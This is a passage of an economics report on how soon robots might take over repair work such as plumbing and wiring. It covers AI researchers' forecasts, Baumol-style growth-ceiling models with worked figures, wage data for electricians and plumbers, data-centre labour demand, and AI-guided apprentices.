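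If robots today are where self-driving cars were in 1987, paid repairs without a worker would begin around 2059, or around 2039 if they are where those cars were in 2007. Robots that fold laundry in ordinary homes seem closer to the 2007 stage, but robots that make repairs in unfamiliar basements have barely reached the 1987 stage.

Robots may take less time than driverless cars. Much of the delay with cars came before 2012, when neural networks took over from older methods of recognising images, and today's robots start with far better AI. A repair robot can also stop and ask for help more safely than a car in moving traffic. But the developers of driverless cars could buy a reliable car and add sensors to it, while nobody sells a reliable robot hand. When a reader asked Brooks whether such cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50, he replied that people had made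 the same mistake of thinking "this time is different" about the earlier technologies. His warning is fair, but it doesn't rule out shorter cycles.

Driverless cars also still need people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't answer quickly enough, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo has since changed the software to rely less on such checks. This problem would be worse for repair robots, because a storm or a hard frost causes many faults at once, and all the robots would need help on the same night.

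### What forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains the forecast closest to repair work. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" within 17 years, or by about 2040. Each task in the survey received around 250 estimates.

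A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. The 2040 date is therefore for something like a successful demonstration rather than a robot that electricians can buy. Wiring a new home is also easier than repairing an old one.

The same researchers gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Progress on physical tasks has been much closer to the forecast. The researchers expected AI to fold laundry within ten years, and robots can now do it. But robots still struggle to insert a plug, so wiring a house looks distant.

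The AI researchers surveyed also got the order wrong, since they expected wiring to be automated ten years before the mathematics. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. No kind of repair or construction made the top five. The researchers seem to have underestimated AI at their own kind of work, but that is weak evidence that they also underestimated robots, or that robots will wire houses well before 2040.

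Small differences in wording changed the answers by decades. The researchers surveyed saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the equivalent date for every occupation at 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

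Newer forecasts mostly concern desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person, so the system would not need to include a robot that could do repairs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050.

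Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects change sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which, taken literally, includes repair.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | A leading laboratory could make AI wire a new home | About 2040 (even odds) |
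| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (even odds) |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (even odds) |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Dexterity in real use stops being "pathetic" beside human hands | After 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, for non-physical work | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
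| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

### What would make the rate jump

The clearest early sign would be a general-purpose model that is good at physical tasks such as inserting plugs, threading cables and loosening stuck bolts, even with objects it has never seen. Goldberg and Brooks expect current methods to fail at these tasks. If a model succeeded without new hardware, that would undermine both their arguments. If it succeeded only after engineers added touch sensors, that would support Brooks's argument but still speed up progress.

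Recordings of repairs could have a similar effect if they train robots well. HUMXN or a rival could test this by training a robot on recordings from some homes and trying it in others. If the robot's success rate rose steadily with the number of homes recorded, investors could estimate what a reliable robot plumber would cost, and raising money for more recordings would be easier.

A third possibility is a machine that pays for itself by doing one narrow repair and keeps all the data from that work, as Ambi's machines do when sorting packages. The machines that seal gas joints or connect live wires are possible starting points because they already work on real networks and encounter some variation.

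Even a sudden breakthrough would take years to reach most streets, because the robots would have to be built first. Hyundai's planned factory would make 30,000 a year, so it would need about a century to make one for each of the 3.1 million workers in the four main American repair occupations. If world production of humanoids doubled every year from the 13,000 made in 2025, it would reach 3.1 million a year in about eight years.

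## What follows for wages and growth if repair stays human?

If machines take over most other work and people still do the repairs, repairs will become expensive compared with almost everything else. They could also limit how far the economy can grow, even though repairers are a small part of the workforce. That limit may be a long way off, because in a simple model where repair has a 5% share and everything else can be automated, output can still grow twentyfold. Wages show little sign so far that repair is becoming more expensive. According to the main survey of employers, American electricians' and plumbers' pay rose more slowly than prices in the year to May 2025, despite a boom in building data centres.

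### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in one part of the economy, wages tend to rise in the others too, because employers compete for the same workers. The higher wages push up prices where productivity hasn't risen.

Suppose a tap takes an hour to make and an hour to fit, and both workers earn $30 an hour. If the factory then becomes four times as productive and wages double everywhere, the labour in making the tap costs $15 and the labour in fitting it costs $60. Fitting still takes an hour, but its labour cost has gone from equal to that of making the tap to four times as much.

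Plumbers gain from this because their wages buy many more taps. But the mechanism depends on wages rising in the rest of the economy. If automation instead puts many people out of work, some may try to become plumbers, and plumbers' pay could stagnate.

### How a small share of work can limit growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their conclusion that sectors that are hard to improve would still limit growth even if AI could replace people in generating ideas. Charles Jones and others have since developed this into models of "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's main example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because one rubber seal failed.

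The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one thing with another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when repairs become 10% more expensive relative to other things, people buy only about 5% less repair relative to those things. With that elasticity, total output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-s}{A} + \dfrac{s}{B}}$$

where *s* is the weight of repair, *A* is the output of automated tasks and *B* is the output of repair. Suppose *s* is 5%, *B* stays at 1 and *A* keeps growing. If each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, repair's share of all income is *sY/B*.

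| Output of automated tasks (*A*) | Total output (*Y*) | Repair's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 20 | Approaches 100% |

Output can never exceed 1/*s*, or 20. The last column shows an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, in which people spend most of their income on the one thing machines haven't made cheap.

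Output per person would take about 150 years to reach the twentyfold ceiling at 2% a year, roughly the long-run American growth rate, and 11 years at 30%. So the ceiling matters little in practice unless growth speeds up enormously. But repair starts to slow growth well before output reaches the ceiling. When automated output has grown tenfold, total output has grown only sevenfold.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. With *B* at 1, the general formula is

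$$\text{ceiling} = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

For the same 5%, an elasticity of 0.75 gives a ceiling of 8,000, and with an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a ceiling of 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing can't easily replace other things. None of this evidence measures repair in particular, and the elasticity for repair probably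 varies, since a household can put off mending a dripping tap but not a burst pipe.

### How soon would the limit bite?

Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of work that people may keep doing for at least several decades. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy and calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of theirs, output would rise by half.

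In one of the two versions of their simulations of the future, machines improve at the pace seen across American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Assuming that 3% of tasks can never be automated hardly changes the path for 75 years, because so many other tasks still need people.

In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and if every task can eventually be automated, income becomes infinite around 2060. A real economy can't have infinite income, so the date mainly indicates when the model breaks down. But whether machines can do the last few tasks matters much sooner in this version.

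The slower version looks too cautious for cognitive tasks, given AI's recent progress at desk work, but it is closer to robots' progress at repair. Both versions depend on an estimate of how many tasks machines have already taken over, which Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT and call a "heroic measurement". When they halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

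Other economists doubt that weak links have to slow growth this much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects the need to automate so many of them to delay the large gains.

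### Could the economy grow without more repair?

A fixed amount of human work limits growth only if the economy needs more of that work as it grows. On this basis, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential, so growth can't continue unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

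No economy can do without power and water, and Restrepo lists maintaining infrastructure among the likely bottlenecks, but argues that machines will do this work too. Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost, by controlling machines where the work is physical, and that computing power will keep growing. An economy that kept adding computers while the number of repairs stayed fixed would be wasting them, so it would eventually use some for repairs.

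Restrepo and Jones therefore disagree less about economics than they first seem to. If robots can eventually do repairs at a bearable cost, repair is a temporary bottleneck; otherwise, Restrepo's conclusion doesn't apply to it. Owners can avoid some repairs by replacing a pipe instead of mending it, but a person or a machine still has to lay the new pipe.

In Restrepo's model, repairers' pay can rise while nobody else can do their work, but only up to the cost of a machine that could. If a robot could do a plumber's work for $90 an hour, plumbers could charge up to $90, however rich their customers became. If the robot's cost later fell to $40, plumbers would have to lower their rate to $40 too. Restrepo expects pay to drop suddenly if the obstacle was knowing how to automate the work, and gradually if it was a shortage of computing power. Repairers' pay would probably fall gradually even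 after a breakthrough, because companies would have to build the robots first.

In this model, workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But the share of income paid as wages would shrink towards zero, and most income would go to the owners of computers.

### What has happened to pay

If repair were already becoming a costly bottleneck, repairers' pay should be rising faster than other people's, but the evidence for that is weak. Amtec's *The State of U.S. Construction Wages* (2026), a staffing company's summary of official data, reports that median pay rose 1.3% for both electricians and plumbers in the year to May 2025. Wagedex's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Salary*, also based on official data, shows a rise of 3.0% for power-line workers. Its inflation adjustment implies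 that prices rose about 2.4%, so of the three groups, only power-line workers gained after inflation, and only slightly. Over the ten years to 2025, their pay rose 6.1% after inflation.

The government's household survey gives a very different result for electricians than the employer survey does. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, their median weekly earnings rose from $1,214 in 2024 to $1,376 in 2025. Payscale, which sells pay data, reports figures closer to the employer survey's in *The skilled trades are having a media moment*.

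| Source of the figures | Workers | Latest yearly rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey of employers | Electricians | 1.3% |
| Official survey of employers | Plumbers | 1.3% |
| Official survey of employers | Power-line workers | 3.0% |
| Official survey of households | Full-time electricians | 13% |
| Payscale | Electricians, by level | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Payscale | Plumbers, by level | 0.8% to 3.6% |

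Overtime may explain part of the gap, because the household survey includes it and the employer survey doesn't. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that data centres have brought union electricians a lot of overtime. The employer survey also combines several years of responses, so sudden changes are slow to appear in it. But the household figure is erratic. It rose by 9% in 2012 and fell by 7% in 2014, so the jump in 2025 could be partly noise. Another year of data should help show whether it is.

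The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 9% between 2025 and 2035, three times the average for all occupations, and the number of power-line workers to grow by about 10%. It projects 72,700 openings for electricians each year, of which only about 7,600 would come from growth. Roughly nine in ten would come from electricians retiring or changing occupation.

Estimates of the current shortage are less reliable. ITIF's *Construction industry facing worker shortage driven by growth of data centers* (2026) put it at about 439,000 workers in November 2025. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a builders' association that wants 349,000 extra workers in 2026. Both figures cover the whole construction industry, and the association's members would benefit from a larger supply of workers. If there were a severe nationwide shortage of licensed tradespeople,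 employers would probably have raised pay faster.

### How much do data centres explain?

Data centres have clearly raised pay in some places. In Abilene, Texas, one electrical contractor lost 42 electricians in a single day, according to *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), a Chinese news report. A local electrician guessed that the data centre there paid at least three times as much as local firms. Broader estimates are lower. ITIF puts the premium at up to 30% over typical construction jobs, while Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* mentions reports of specialists doubling their pay.

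The rest of the town then waits longer for an electrician. House builders in Abilene have faced higher costs and delays. A data centre can therefore make nearby repairs more expensive even if robots and AI have not changed how people do them.

The data centre boom seems to have only a small effect on construction wages nationally. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* finds no dramatic rise in pay across the country. Oxford Economics expects data centres to make up 4.5% of American construction in 2030, a large share for one type of building but a small part of the industry's work.

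Studies disagree about how data centres affect local wages. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* finds that new data centres leave wages unchanged and raise house prices by 2% to 5%. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* finds a positive effect on wages. Both cover workers in general, so electricians' wages could have risen even where the average worker's didn't.

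We also can't learn much from the boom about whether repair is a weak link, because most of the extra demand is for wiring new buildings. That demand could fall quickly if companies stopped building data centres. Retirement is a more lasting pressure, since about a fifth of American electricians are over 55.

### Could office workers move into the trades?

In the worked example, repairers' share of income rises sharply because nobody else can become a repairer. In practice, high pay would attract people, including office workers who had lost their jobs to AI. More repairers would raise *B*, which would lift the ceiling on output but lower each repairer's pay.

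Training would slow this down. A typical electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work in each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If 40,000 extra people started a five-year apprenticeship every year and all of them finished, six groups would have qualified after ten years, adding 240,000 electricians, or 29% of today's number. In the worked example, when automated output has grown tenfold, 29% more repair lowers pay per repairer by about 29%, which is a large effect but would take a decade.

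Apprentices do useful work while they learn, so some of the effect would come sooner. But they need experienced people to teach them, and those are in short supply. Payscale reports that 70% of supervisors in the electrical industry are baby boomers. An electrician told The Texas Tribune that nobody can produce new electricians in six months. Texas has instead made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, which helps Texas by drawing electricians away from the other three states.

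A 50-year-old accountant with a mortgage may not be able to live on an apprentice's wage, or want to spend the day carrying heavy equipment. People in their early twenties can switch more easily, and may have the most reason to. A Stanford working paper cited by Payscale found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% since ChatGPT appeared.

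Displaced workers would probably affect pay in general maintenance first, because that work usually requires no licence and less training. Pay could therefore fall for people who fix doors and change taps even while there is a shortage of electricians.

### Workers guided by AI

Training might matter less if a beginner could follow instructions from an AI model, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The worker would wear a headset with a camera, and the model would identify the parts, choose a test for the worker to run, interpret the reading and explain the next step.

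Trials of simpler systems have had good results. In a 2017 article in Harvard Business Review, Porter and Heppelmann described a Boeing study in which trainees assembled a section of aircraft wing from 30 parts in 50 steps. Those who saw the instructions overlaid on the parts finished in 35% less time than those who used ordinary drawings, and the number of inexperienced trainees who got it right first time rose by 90%. But the parts were new and the instructions had been prepared for that exact job, whereas a beginner facing a corroded valve would need instructions that nobody had written in advance.

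Evidence from desk work suggests that beginners would gain most from AI assistance. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in 2023 that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff solve 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices solved 34% more, while the assistant had little effect on the most experienced staff. It was trained on conversations that included those of the best staff, so it could pass on some of their knowledge.

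Payscale argues that no algorithm can replace an experienced technician's skill at diagnosis. That is probably too strong, since current models already do well on written repair problems. But a model guiding a worker through a headset can't convey how a bolt feels when it is about to snap. A beginner is also less likely to notice when the model's description of the scene is wrong, which could be fatal beside a live cable.

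One compromise is to have a qualified person check the beginner's work by video. Suppose an electrician who costs $40 an hour finishes a job in two hours, for $80. A guided beginner who costs $20 an hour takes four hours, and the electrician spends half an hour checking. The job then costs $100, so this isn't worth doing if electricians are easy to find. But one electrician could check 16 such jobs in an eight-hour day instead of doing four. If the electrician's cost rose above about $53 an hour, guided beginners would become cheaper.

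Guided beginners would thus cap electricians' pay as robots would, and possibly sooner, because a headset costs far less than a machine with hands. They would also raise the limit on growth. If guidance doubled how much repair the workforce could do, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 20 to 40 without any robots. How much of this could happen in practice would depend on licensing rules, as it would with robots.
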